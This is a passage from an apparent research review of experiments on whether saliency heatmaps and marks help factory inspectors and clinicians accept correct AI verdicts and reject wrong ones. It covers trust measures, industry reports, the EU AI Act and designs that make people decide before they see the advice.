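Two thirds of the chocolate moulds contained a fault, compared with 14% of the boards. The fault rate affects how likely an item is to be good when the highlighted spot is intact. On the imagined line with 1% defective boards, the algorithm flagged 173 good boards and 93 defective ones. If 10% of the highlights on the defective boards are misplaced, about 182 flagged boards will have an intact spot under the highlight, and 173 of them will be good. Inspectors would learn from experience that such boards are safe to approve, and would then pass the 9 or so defective ones.

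### A small study of textile-fibre production

A more recent experiment suggests that people may also pay less attention to the data outside these two tasks. In *Do Users Exploit XAI-saliency Maps in AI-supported Decision Making?*, Azadi, Schobesberger and colleagues (2025) tracked the eye movements of ten people who made 20 decisions about the production of textile fibres. Some participants saw a saliency map with the model's input and output, and the others did not.

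People with the heatmap spent less time looking at the input data and trusted the model more. Their decisions were slightly closer to those of experts, and the heatmap did not slow them down significantly. Azadi and colleagues ask whether the greater suspicion among people without it might be desirable.

With ten participants split between two conditions, one or two unusual people could have produced these differences. The experiment also may not have involved visual inspection. Azadi and colleagues describe the task as predictive maintenance, which means anticipating when equipment will need attention, and do not specify in their presentation whether the input was images or sensor readings. A saliency map can mark important moments in a series of temperature measurements as well as regions of a photograph. The shift of attention away from the input resembles the shorter searches in the chocolate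 experiments, but the study does not establish whether participants overlooked anything as a result.

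## Experiments with clinicians reading medical images

Factory experiments provide little evidence about how professionals respond to wrong verdicts, because the Siemens algorithm made only five errors and the chocolate experiments used volunteers from a university pool. Researchers have studied clinicians more than any other professionals in tasks of this kind, and several experiments deliberately gave them a mixture of right and wrong advice. These experiments can therefore show whether a heatmap makes professionals better at rejecting wrong verdicts or only more willing to accept all verdicts.

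### A model that looked at age instead of lungs

Sarah Jabbour, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, and her colleagues tested 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states between April 2022 and January 2023. The participants read short descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause.

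All participants first assessed two patients without help. They then assessed six more with a model's prediction scores. A randomly chosen 226 participants also saw heatmaps on the X-rays, while the other 231 saw only the scores. The predictions came from a standard model for three of the six patients and from a model the researchers had deliberately biased for the other three.

The researchers presented one biased model as a pneumonia detector, but it had learned to estimate age and gave patients aged 80 or older a high likelihood of pneumonia. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* includes an example in which the model's heatmap marks bones and other areas outside the lungs. The patient did not have pneumonia, but some clinicians diagnosed it.

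Without help, participants were right in 73.0% of their assessments (95% confidence interval 68.3 to 77.8). The table shows how the models changed this:

| Model and display | Accuracy | Change from 73.0%, in points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model, prediction only | 75.9% | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Standard model, with heatmap | 77.4% | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased model, prediction only | 61.7% | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
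| Biased model, with heatmap | 63.9% | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

The biased predictions reduced clinicians' diagnostic accuracy far more than the standard predictions improved it. According to The Hospitalist, a newspaper for hospital doctors, the drop came mainly from lower specificity, meaning that clinicians more often diagnosed illnesses the patients did not have.

Heatmaps reduced the harm by only 2.3 points, with a confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2. A modest benefit is therefore possible, but even the upper end of the interval is less than two thirds of the 11.3-point loss. With the standard model, heatmaps added about 1.5 points, which could also be chance, because the two groups' intervals mostly overlap.

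These figures also give a rough estimate of what share of biased predictions a hospital could tolerate before the model did more harm than good. Without heatmaps, the gains and losses cancel out when about 20% of predictions are biased in this way, since 2.9 ÷ (2.9 + 11.3) ≈ 0.20. With heatmaps, they cancel out at about 33%, since 4.4 ÷ (4.4 + 9.1) ≈ 0.33. This apparent benefit of heatmaps depends on two small effects that the experiment did not measure precisely.

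### Why an irrelevant highlight did not stop them

The US Food and Drug Administration has asked developers of health care AI software to make a model's logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it. Clinicians reviewing the biased models should have been able to spot the problem easily. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the highlights were entirely on areas unrelated to the illness, and that her team had expected participants to notice this and stop relying on the predictions.

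Accuracy alone cannot show whether the clinicians overlooked the strange highlight, saw it and followed the prediction anyway, or did not understand what the colours meant. Jabbour points out that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is meant to communicate. The participants treated patients in hospital and were not imaging specialists, and the researchers acknowledge that other clinicians might have understood the heatmaps better.

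Even a clinician who understood the heatmap would have faced a difficult diagnosis, because colour on the collarbone shows that the model had no good reason to predict pneumonia but does not show that the patient's lungs are clear. The best response is to ignore the prediction and diagnose from the other information, which would bring accuracy back to about 73%. Participants with heatmaps remained 9 points below that.

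The chocolate experiments seem to have found the opposite. People who saw a red box on an intact bar often rejected a correct verdict, while the clinicians accepted wrong verdicts despite an irrelevant highlight. The difference may arise because people could see that the boxed bar was intact and that the system had marked the wrong place, whereas a highlighted normal bone in an X-ray does not contradict a diagnosis of pneumonia unless the viewer asks why the model marked it.

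The experiment was an online survey with no real patients, and half of the participants were 34 or younger. Participants always saw the cases without a model first, so practice or fatigue may have affected the changes from the baseline. The order does not affect the comparison between people with and without heatmaps, because it was the same for both groups.

### Arrows on X-rays with correct advice

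Two other experiments used marks drawn by experts, so the results did not depend on whether a heatmap method had worked properly. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) tested 106 radiologists and 117 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, who often read chest X-rays but have much less training in it than radiologists.

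Each participant reviewed eight patients online and received written findings and a suggested diagnosis for each. For four of the patients, arrows on the X-ray pointed to the place that supported the diagnosis. A senior radiologist had prepared both the advice and the arrows, but half of the participants believed they came from an AI system called CHEST-AI. The others believed they came from an experienced radiologist. The analysis covers six of the eight cases, because one X-ray was normal and had nothing to mark, and a technical fault removed the arrows from another.

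Arrows raised the accuracy of the internal and emergency physicians by 5.7 percentage points. Radiologists improved by 3.4 points, which was not statistically significant. They had little room to improve, as they were right in 88% of cases even without arrows and when they thought the advice came from a person. In the one case that many participants got wrong, the arrow seemed to help radiologists too.

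All the advice was correct, and Gaube and colleagues counted a diagnosis as accurate if the participant agreed with the advice. Someone who accepted every suggestion without opening an X-ray would therefore have scored 100%. The experiment shows that correctly placed arrows reduce underreliance, but it does not show whether they helped physicians see the disease or simply made the advice more persuasive. Gaube and colleagues suspect that their participants would also have accepted wrong advice, because physicians often did in their earlier experiment with the same materials.

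The arrows had little effect on how confident the physicians felt. Internal and emergency physicians rated advice marked with arrows only 0.24 points higher on a seven-point scale, although it made them noticeably more likely to reach the right diagnosis.

### Boxes or typical examples

In 2022, researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the University of Maryland ran a similar experiment that included wrong advice. They tested 132 radiologists and 88 physicians in internal or emergency medicine on eight chest X-rays. For each participant, six randomly chosen cases came with correct advice and the other two with incorrect advice.

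The physicians first looked at the X-ray on their own. They then saw a suggested diagnosis, a confidence level between 65% and 94%, and one of two kinds of explanation. A local explanation put a box around the region that supposedly supported the diagnosis. A global explanation showed a typical X-ray of the suggested disease next to the patient's. Three radiologists had created both kinds, including those for the wrong diagnoses, so the experiment tested how people respond to plausible marks but not how faithful a real heatmap would be.

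| | Box on the X-ray | Typical example |
|---|---|---|
| Right diagnosis, correct advice | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Right diagnosis, wrong advice | 23.6% | 26.1% |
| Time spent on correct advice | 19.0 seconds | 22.7 seconds |
| Time spent on wrong advice | 19.6 seconds | 23.5 seconds |

When the advice was correct, physicians who saw the box made significantly more correct diagnoses than those who saw the typical example. When the advice was wrong, both groups were right only about a quarter of the time, and the small difference between them may be due to chance. Over all cases, physicians with boxes were right in 586 of 774 diagnoses (75.7%). Accepting every suggestion would have given 75.3%, so their own expertise added almost nothing to the accuracy of the advice.

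The results for individual cases fit the idea that a mark helps most when an abnormality is easy to overlook. When the advice correctly named a rib fracture, 64% of physicians shown a box reached the right diagnosis, compared with 46% of those shown a typical example. For a collapsed right lung, 97% of each group did. Each percentage is based on 69 to 91 diagnoses, and the researchers did not design the experiment to compare individual cases.

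Radiologists benefited from the box only when the stated confidence was low, while the other physicians benefited only when it was high. The researchers suggest that boxes labeled with high confidence may especially sway non-specialists. But they also drew tighter boxes for high-confidence advice, so the result may reflect the size of the box as well as the stated confidence.

They also measured "simple trust", their term for how strongly and quickly physicians moved towards or away from the advice. It was higher with boxes, whether the advice was right or wrong, and the researchers warn that boxes may encourage people to rely on advice without checking it. One weakness of the measure is that it divides agreement by time, so a physician who accepts a suggestion after 10 seconds scores twice as high as one who accepts it after 20. A box takes less time to read than a second X-ray, which alone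 could raise the score.

The experiment shows that boxes worked better than typical examples when the advice was correct. It doesn't show whether boxes worked better than a diagnosis and a confidence level alone, because it didn't test that condition.

### Radiographers who saw the heatmap before the verdict

Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, examined heatmaps separately from the AI's verdict. Their 94 participants were 40 qualified radiographers, who take X-rays and sometimes interpret them, and 54 students. Each participant looked for fractures or other abnormalities in three assigned examinations from a set of 21, all of arms or hands.

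The clinicians judged each image first without a heatmap and then with one. After all the images in an examination, they saw the model's prediction and its confidence level, and made another decision. The model was a neural network that had performed well on its original test images but did poorly on these, with only 12 of 21 predictions correct. One of the wrong predictions, for an abnormal examination, had a confidence level of 99.3%.

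The table shows average accuracy at each stage:

| Examinations | No help | After the heatmap | After the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 52.2% | 52.8% | 60.6% |
| Model right | 49.2% | 49.2% | 62.6% |
| Model wrong | 62.3% | 58.8% | 57.5% |
| Abnormality present | 62.7% | 58.5% | 70.3% |
| No abnormality | 47.8% | 48.6% | 53.4% |

Heatmaps alone gave no overall benefit, and they significantly reduced accuracy on examinations with an abnormality. This may be partly because a heatmap without a verdict leaves people to guess whether the colour marks signs of a fracture or of healthy bone. A misplaced highlight could also have drawn attention away from the fracture, as happened with the chocolate moulds, but Rainey and colleagues did not record where people looked.

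The model's verdict helped participants when it was right but, on average, made them less accurate when it was wrong. Participants had initially done better on the examinations the model got wrong than on those it got right, so they were well placed to correct its errors, but many abandoned correct answers instead. By the end, accuracy on the examinations the model got wrong had fallen by 9.6 points among students and 4.3 points among qualified radiographers.

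Students also reported changing their minds more often than qualified radiographers did. After the heatmap, they reported doing so in 23.5% of responses, compared with 14.3% for radiographers, and after the verdict in 32.7%, compared with 19.3%. Both groups' trust in AI fell by 0.7 points on a scale from 0 to 5 during the study, but participants still followed some of the wrong verdicts.

The rise in the last column of the table is hard to attribute to the verdict alone, because the first two columns show decisions about single images, while the last shows decisions about a whole examination, made after participants had seen all the views. A fracture hidden from one angle may be obvious from another. The low accuracy before any help also suggests poor viewing conditions. Forty participants used a mobile phone, and only three used a workstation designed for medical images.

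### How accuracy can rise while people catch fewer errors

The radiologists in the experiment by Senoner and colleagues overruled fewer wrong verdicts with heatmaps (50.8% against 57.7%), yet their balanced accuracy rose. The average numbers of correct decisions per radiologist show how both can be true:

| | Score only | Score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Following one of the 45 correct verdicts | 32.6 | 36.9 |
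| Overruling one of the 5 wrong verdicts | 2.9 | 2.5 |
| Total | 35.5 | 39.5 |

With the heatmap, clinicians made about 4.4 more correct decisions in the first row and about 0.3 fewer in the second. Balanced accuracy, which weights the images differently, rose for a similar reason.

The result depends on how often the algorithm is right. If a is the share of correct verdicts, and people's response to each kind of verdict stays the same, then

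change in correct decisions, in points = 9.7 × a − 6.9 × (1 − a)

The gain is 8 points at a = 0.9 and disappears only if a falls to about 0.42. A hospital that measured total accuracy would therefore see an improvement with almost any usable algorithm, even though its radiologists were accepting more of the algorithm's errors.

With heatmaps, the radiologists were only slightly better at telling correct verdicts from wrong ones. The share of correct verdicts they followed exceeded the share of wrong ones they followed by 32.9 percentage points with heatmaps and 30.1 points with the score alone.

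The other experiments can be compared in the same way. The next table shows how the mark or heatmap changed accuracy in percentage points:

| Experiment | Comparison | Advice right | Advice wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senoner and colleagues, radiologists | Heatmap against score only | +9.7 | −6.9 |
| Jabbour and colleagues | Heatmap against prediction only | +1.5 (standard model) | +2.3 (biased model) |
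| Johns Hopkins and Maryland | Box against typical example | +7.5 | −2.5 |
| Rainey and colleagues | Heatmap alone against no help | 0.0 | −3.5 |
| Gaube and colleagues, non-radiologists | Arrow against no arrow | +5.7 | Not tested |

The largest gains are all in the column for correct advice. Three of the four changes for wrong advice are losses, but none of these experiments established statistically that the mark made people better or worse at resisting wrong advice. The wrong-advice results come from few cases and the comparisons differ, so an average of that column would mean little.

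### Null results and wrong advice in other specialties

Heatmaps do not always improve clinicians' accuracy, even when the model's predictions do. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review from 2026, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone and 87.7% with a model's prediction. Adding a SmoothGrad heatmap brought them to 88.5%, which was not a statistically significant improvement. The review rates this study as one of eight with a low risk of bias, about 16% of those it covers. The heatmap condition came last, so any benefit from practice would have raised accuracy in that condition.

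Clinicians also follow wrong advice in experiments not designed to compare heatmaps. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues with 27 radiologists. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each image. Its first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The most experienced radiologists categorised 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

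Dermatologists were less easily swayed by advice in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), where they gave their own answer before seeing it. Their accuracy rose by 3% with correct advice and fell by 7% with incorrect advice. Answering first may have made them less susceptible, but the tasks also differed in difficulty and in how convincing the wrong advice was.

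The form of an explanation can also matter when the explanation is text. *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* reports a 2026 experiment by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues in which a language model explained its suggestions to radiologists. The radiologists made the best diagnoses when the model gave step-by-step reasoning. A list of possible diagnoses made them more likely to follow wrong suggestions, even though doctors know that format well, so a familiar explanation is not necessarily safer. The experiment does not show how people would respond to a heatmap.

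### From the clinic to the inspection line

Inspectors usually have less time than these clinicians had. In the Johns Hopkins and Maryland experiment, physicians spent about 20 seconds on the advice alone, after studying the X-ray. A typical Siemens worker spent 5 seconds on the whole board, so an inspector is unlikely to reason at length about why a heatmap patch lies on a barcode. Clinicians in an online survey did not reliably draw the right conclusion from such a patch.

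Inspectors can often check a marked spot against a reference photograph, which clinicians cannot do. The clinical results therefore apply better to faults that are a matter of judgement, such as a faint stain or a slightly uneven weld, than to missing components.

The correct verdict is also easier to establish for many manufactured products. Rainey and colleagues had to rely on a consensus of radiology reports, whereas an engineer can test a circuit board electrically or cut open a weld. A plant can use items checked this way to measure how often its inspectors accept the classifier's wrong verdicts with and without heatmaps.

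In both settings, the benefit depended on the reader's training. Internal and emergency physicians gained more from arrows than radiologists did, and students changed their minds more readily than qualified radiographers. New inspectors may likewise gain the most from correct highlights, but they may also be the most likely to be misled by the classifier's mistakes. Experienced mammogram readers were still at risk of being misled, so a plant cannot rely on senior staff to catch those mistakes.

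The consequences of a miss influence which errors a heatmap can reduce. For the cautious radiologists in the experiment by Senoner and colleagues, these errors were false alarms. Inspectors under pressure to keep a production line moving may instead approve too much. A heatmap could then help them catch more of the defects the classifier flags, but agreeing with the classifier more often would also lead them to approve more of the defects it misses.

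In the experiments with biased models, arrows, boxes or radiographers, no participant saw more than nine patients. An inspector may see hundreds of items in a shift, and if the classifier relies on a repair sticker, the heatmap would highlight the sticker again and again. The repetition might make the fault obvious, or the inspector might get used to the red patch and stop noticing it.

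## Trust ratings, interviews and reports from working plants

Much of the evidence on heatmaps consists of ratings and interviews, which record inspectors' attitudes rather than their decisions, because this evidence is easier to collect. Asking inspectors whether they trust the system takes only a few minutes, but measuring how often they accept the system's wrong verdicts requires a set of items whose true condition the plant knows.

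### How researchers measure trust and reliance

Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), people rated six statements from 1 to 7, including "I trust the AI" and "I can depend on the AI".

The simplest measure of reliance is agreement, the share of the system's verdicts that match a person's final decision. It includes decisions the person would have made anyway. Suppose an inspector agrees with 90 of 100 verdicts but would have made the same decision alone on 85 of them. Agreement is 90%, but the inspector switched to the system's verdict in only 5 of the 15 cases where their own decision differed, or 33%.

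When people estimate a quantity, researchers can measure how far they move towards the advice. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022) describes this measure, the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If an inspector judges a crack to be 4 millimetres long, sees a suggestion of 8 and settles on 7, the weight is 3/4 = 0.75. That is a good result if the crack is 8 millimetres long and a bad one if it is 4.

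How much people trust a system can differ from how much they rely on it. Raees and Papangelis point out that people may have to rely on a system they distrust, or may trust one highly because its outputs tend to match their own judgments. In a study by Rainey and colleagues, radiographers and students lost trust in AI during the experiment but still followed some of its wrong answers.

Trust can also rise while decisions get worse. Suppose a classifier is right about 80 of 100 boards, and a heatmap changes an inspector's behaviour as follows:

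| | Without heatmap | With heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Trust rating (1 to 7) | 4.5 | 5.3 |
| Verdicts followed, of 100 | 78 | 90 |
| Correct verdicts followed, of 80 | 72 | 76 |
| Wrong verdicts overruled, of 20 | 14 | 6 |
| Correct decisions, of 100 | 86 | 82 |

With the heatmap, the inspector accepts four more correct verdicts but also eight more wrong ones. A plant that measured only trust or agreement would consider the heatmap a success.

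Even a score for "appropriate reliance" can hide this if it combines responses to correct and wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised such a score by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons. But people overruled 37.7% of wrong advice with explanations and 40.0% without them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### Confidence ratings from 206 online participants

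Karran, Demazure and colleagues (2022), in *Designing for Confidence*, showed 206 online participants photographs of everyday objects, each with a network's label and a map of the evidence for that label. The map was a cloud of points, a heatmap or an outline, shown over the photograph or on a black background. Participants also saw a second picture of the same kind of object, then rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed with the statement "I am confident that the system will correctly identify the next picture."

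Average confidence was 5.01 with the map over the photograph and 4.55 with the map on black. Confidence averaged 5.27 after a correct label and 4.29 after a wrong one. The background has no bearing on the network's accuracy, but it changed confidence about half as much as the correctness of the label did.

The type of map mattered much less. The cloud of points scored slightly higher for confidence than the outline (4.85 against 4.73), although Karran and colleagues had expected the outline to score highest because it has the clearest shape. This difference came from the maps on black, as the three types had almost the same ratings when laid over the photograph. A second experiment, with 19 people, used pupil size to estimate mental effort. The type of display affected both effort and confidence, but the difference in effort did not explain the difference in confidence.

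After seeing the network make a mistake, people were still slightly confident in it, with ratings just above 4, the middle of the scale. That confidence may have been justified, because the question was about the next picture and the network labelled about 78% of the pictures correctly. The rating reflects a general expectation about the network, whereas an operator has to decide whether to accept a particular classification. Participants could also spot most mistakes without the help of a map, because the researchers had chosen objects that are easy to name. The experiment had no condition without a map, so it cannot show whether any of the maps made people more confident than the label alone would have.

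### Higher trust in less accurate models

In a more recent study, people placed more trust in less accurate models. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026) compared gradient maps from three versions of a classifier. The first had ordinary training, the second had adversarial training, which uses images altered to mislead the network, and the third had adversarial training plus a step that smooths the network's internal channels.

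The participants were 65 graduate students with at least a year's experience in computer vision. Each saw 20 images, half of them pictures of clothing and half small photographs of animals and vehicles, with a map from each version. They did not know which version had produced a map. For every map, they rated the statement "Based on this explanation, I trust the model's classification" from 1 to 5. The table sets their ratings beside the accuracy of the three versions on unaltered test images:

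| Training | Trust rating | Accuracy, clothing | Accuracy, small photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.02 | 89.9% | 90.9% |
| Adversarial | 3.08 | 79.9% | 80.5% |
| Adversarial with smoothing | 3.14 | 80.3% | 80.8% |

The two versions that earned more trust were about 10 percentage points less accurate, and their maps were hardly more faithful. On a test that removes the highest-ranked pixels, where a higher score is better, the three versions scored 0.21 to 0.23 for clothing and 0.20 to 0.24 for the small photographs.

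The students were probably responding to the maps' appearance. They often described the ordinary version's maps as too noisy, and 58% chose the smoothed version's maps as the easiest to understand. An engineer may still have good reasons to prefer adversarial training. It raised accuracy from 9.5% to 67.7% on clothing pictures altered to mislead the network, and it made the maps more stable when Bhusal and colleagues added noise to an image. But an operator cannot see either advantage in a single map.

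A higher rating shows that people find a display clearer or more reassuring, which may make them more willing to use it. It does not show that the map is faithful, that the model is accurate or that people will reject the model's errors. People may not even separate these qualities when they answer. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) uses pictures of skin lesions to examine whether people distinguish trust, trustworthiness and accuracy.

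### What people in industry say

Siemens' *The rise of industrial explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2023) draws on interviews with 36 experts, each lasting 45 to 60 minutes. It concludes that explanations are useful at every stage of an industrial AI project, from planning to maintenance. Siemens has an interest in this conclusion, because it employed 21 of the experts and the paper ends by promoting its AI products.

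The experts included 11 data scientists, eight managers, three salespeople and two service technicians, but the listed roles include no line inspectors. The interviews therefore mainly show what people who build, sell and manage these systems think of them. The experiment at the company's factory in Zug is much better evidence of how heatmaps affect inspectors.

The interviews are more informative where they depart from the sales message. Some data scientists preferred performance figures and doubted that explanation methods could handle complex models. Developers valued explanations for debugging, while service technicians wanted to know how certain the system was and what had caused an alarm. According to Siemens, most methods give results in terms only AI specialists understand, so someone has to translate them for everyone else.

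The paper also reports that end users tend to fear losing their jobs to AI, while managers worry about whether it is reliable. An inspector who fears being replaced may give a system a low trust rating however good its heatmaps are.

Oppermann and colleagues are more concerned that workers will depend too much on automation and gradually lose the ability to question its decisions or diagnose a fault. They also warn of "explanation fatigue" and suggest that displays should adapt to the user's experience and leave out explanations the user no longer needs. For example, a display could stop marking a harmless reflection that an inspector has seen marked in red a hundred times, but it would then have to tell that reflection from a similar-looking defect.

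They also propose a timeline that shows when users overrode the classifier. A plant could use it to measure agreement during normal work without a questionnaire. To measure overreliance, the plant would also have to test a random sample of boards, including boards that both the classifier and the inspector had passed.

### Ceramic inspection at Sandia

The US government's Sandia National Laboratories is introducing anomaly maps for inspecting ceramic parts of nuclear weapons. Buntz (2026), in *Sandia turns to lightweight AI to speed up ceramic inspections*, writes that under the old method, inspectors needed one to two years of training and spent up to an hour at a microscope on each part. The new system takes optical images of the surface and acoustic images of the interior. It divides the images into patches and marks those that look unusual, much as PatchCore does.

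Operators see the raw image and the anomaly overlay side by side, so the colours cannot hide a hairline crack. They can enlarge the image, measure a feature, confirm or override the finding, and add a label such as "crack". If an operator cannot tell what a marked spot is, the part goes to manual examination or engineering review. Without this third option, the operator would have to guess between "approve" and "reject".

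The system lists findings by anomaly score, with the most suspicious first. An operator may be able to reject a bad part after looking at one image, instead of finding the defect after 45 minutes at the microscope. The order helps less with a defect that has a low score, because its image will be near the end of the list. If operators get used to stopping after the first few images, they will miss it.

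Sandia aims to complete inspections within minutes and catch more than 99% of defects (a recall above 99%). Jesse Adamczyk, the engineer who leads the project, estimates that manual inspection is roughly 80% effective across industry, but this figure is not a measurement of Sandia's inspectors. He also says that training now takes about a week and that operators welcome the system because it is easier on their eyes. Their enthusiasm is a good reason to expect them to use it, but it does not show how often they accept a wrong anomaly map.

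Rare defects make the system hard to test. Some, such as discolouration or foreign material in the ceramic, appear in at most one part in a thousand, so the team makes its own examples by marking parts or hitting them with a hammer. A system that finds hammer damage may still miss a flaw that develops during production. The operators' labels will also become training data for later models, so a wrong label could affect future verdicts as well as the part being inspected.

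None of the three sources (the Siemens interviews, the workshops held by Oppermann and colleagues, and the Sandia article) followed operators over months of production and measured their decisions with and without heatmaps. They therefore do not show whether operators learn to recognise the classifier's typical mistakes or gradually stop checking its outputs.

### The dispute over whether explanations calibrate trust

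Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, reject the idea that explanations help people match their trust to a system's reliability. They argue that people take the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence without examining its content. In one experiment they cite, people handled the AI's wrong predictions best in the conditions they liked and trusted least.

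They also argue on logical grounds against explaining one model with a second, simpler one. If the second model matches the first completely, the first needs no separate explanation. If it does not, people need a third model to explain how the two differ, and so on without end. But an explanation can be incomplete and still useful. An engineer who sees a red patch on a repair sticker can cover the sticker and see whether the score changes, without needing another model to interpret the heatmap. Afroogh and colleagues accept that such tools help developers with debugging.

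Some of their evidence concerns written explanations from language models, which may affect people differently from heatmaps. They also cite an experiment in which Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians a biased model's predictions. That experiment supports the claim that heatmaps failed to protect the clinicians from the model's bias, but not the claim that heatmaps lowered their accuracy further, since accuracy fell at least as much without them.

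The best reply to this critique is *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* by Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), which appeared before it and answers earlier versions of it. They argue that an explanation can be useful without reproducing the system's reasoning. Human experts often give reasons that do not match how they reached a judgement, and other people still rely on those reasons. An explanation may also help a doctor predict how the output would change with a different input, though the impossibility theorems show that Integrated Gradients and similar methods cannot guarantee this.

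Hatherley and colleagues cite as evidence the experiment by Senoner and colleagues, in which heatmaps made radiologists more accurate, and attribute the gain to people following correct predictions and overruling wrong ones. This explanation fits the Siemens workers well but not the radiologists, who overruled slightly fewer wrong predictions with heatmaps than without. The radiologists' gain is therefore evidence that heatmaps can improve average accuracy, but not that they helped radiologists recognise the algorithm's errors.

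Broader research on AI advice does not settle the dispute. In the 22 experimental studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, attempts to improve reliance, for example by adding explanations, had a positive effect in seven, a negative effect in five and no explicit effect in six. Twenty of the studies tested novices, so the review contains little evidence about trained inspectors.

Both sides want to make people think before they accept a verdict. Afroogh and colleagues suggest asking users why a recommendation might be wrong. Hatherley and colleagues suggest making people wait 30 seconds or decide for themselves first. Inspectors on the line in Zug had about ten seconds per board, so a line like that couldn't add a 30-second wait to every board, but the wait might be practical for a few doubtful cases.

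They differ mainly on what should support trust. Afroogh and colleagues want experts to test and certify the system's outputs, just as clinical trials established that the painkiller acetaminophen works although scientists do not fully understand how. An inspector could learn from certification how often a classifier is right, but not whether it is right about the board on the screen. A heatmap can help with that decision if the inspector can check the marked spot, as the Siemens workers could. If the spot is ambiguous, as on many X-rays, the critics' warning matters more.

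### What the EU AI Act requires

Articles 13 and 14 of the European Union's AI Act set requirements for systems it classes as high-risk, but don't prescribe heatmaps. Article 13 requires such a system to be transparent enough for users to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Siemens quotes this requirement from the 2021 draft, and the final Act keeps it. Article 14 requires that the people who oversee the system be able to override it and to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on its output automatically.

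Under Article 6 of the EU AI Act, a system is high-risk if it is a product covered by certain EU laws, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an outside conformity assessment. The Act also lists particular high-risk uses, such as recruitment. Software that helps diagnose disease from X-rays will often be high-risk, but a factory classifier that only sorts boards by quality probably would not be.

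An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. A company that adds heatmaps to meet the transparency requirement will still have to consider automation bias, because people may accept an output more quickly when it is easier to interpret.

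## Experiments that change the display, the training or the order of work

Designers have tried changing when a classifier's verdict appears, what users learn beforehand or what the screen shows, so that users question the verdict before they accept it. Only some of the experiments used heatmaps, and several recorded ratings instead of decisions, so most of the evidence applies only indirectly to a production line.

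### Deciding before the advice appears

People who see advice immediately may check only whether it looks reasonable, without working out their own answer. Design features that interrupt this habit are called cognitive forcing functions. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three of them with 199 online participants.

Participants looked at a photograph of a meal, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a substitute with a similar flavour. A simulated AI recognised the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. In two ordinary designs, its suggestion appeared immediately with an explanation, and one of the two also stated a confidence level when the AI was unsure. In the three forcing designs, people either decided first and could then revise their answer, clicked a button to see the suggestion, or waited 30 seconds for it. These are the results for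 picking the ingredient:

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing reduced overreliance by 16 percentage points, but on the meals that the AI got wrong, people still did much worse than those who had no AI. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the results don't support choosing a 30-second wait over a button.

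Accuracy over all meals hardly changed, probably because forcing also made people follow fewer correct suggestions. A quarter of the suggestions were wrong, so the table implies these accuracies for the meals that the AI got right:

suggestion at once: (56 − 0.25 × 8) ÷ 0.75 = 72%

forcing designs: (57 − 0.25 × 27) ÷ 0.75 = 67%

The calculation is rough because the published averages are statistically adjusted. It suggests that forcing gains 19 points when the AI is wrong and loses about 5 when it is right, so the gains and losses cancel out when about 21% of suggestions are wrong. The Siemens algorithm was wrong on 2.5% of the boards. If inspectors responded in the same way, forcing would lower their overall accuracy on those boards, though a plant might accept that if forcing prevented enough missed defects.

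Participants reported more trust in the AI when its suggestion appeared immediately. Trust ratings may therefore fall at a plant that introduces a forcing design, even if its inspectors catch more of the classifier's errors.

The explanations in this experiment were written estimates of carbohydrates and flavour, so it does not show whether forcing works with heatmaps. The radiographers and students whom Rainey and colleagues tested judged every image before they saw a heatmap, and many still gave up correct answers after seeing the verdict. Their experiment had no group that saw everything at once, so deciding first may still have helped somewhat.

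A 30-second wait for every board would be impractical on a line like the one in Zug. A faster version would let inspectors decide from the photograph and show them the classifier's verdict and heatmap only when that verdict differs from theirs. The online workers who inspected the same boards without an algorithm rejected 53.6% of the defective boards and about 9% of the good ones. If their errors were unrelated to the algorithm's, their decisions would have differed from its verdicts on about 31 of the 200 boards. A second look of 5 seconds at each of those would add less than three minutes in total. This arrangement is untested, and it would not catch defects that both the inspector and the classifier miss.

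### Telling users about the model's limits

Training operators beforehand adds no time to inspection. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura and colleagues tested several introductions to a skin-cancer classifier on 418 people in the UK. Participants then rated 15 predictions, each shown with the picture, a melanoma score, a score for the picture's similarity to the model's training data, and an Integrated Gradients heatmap.

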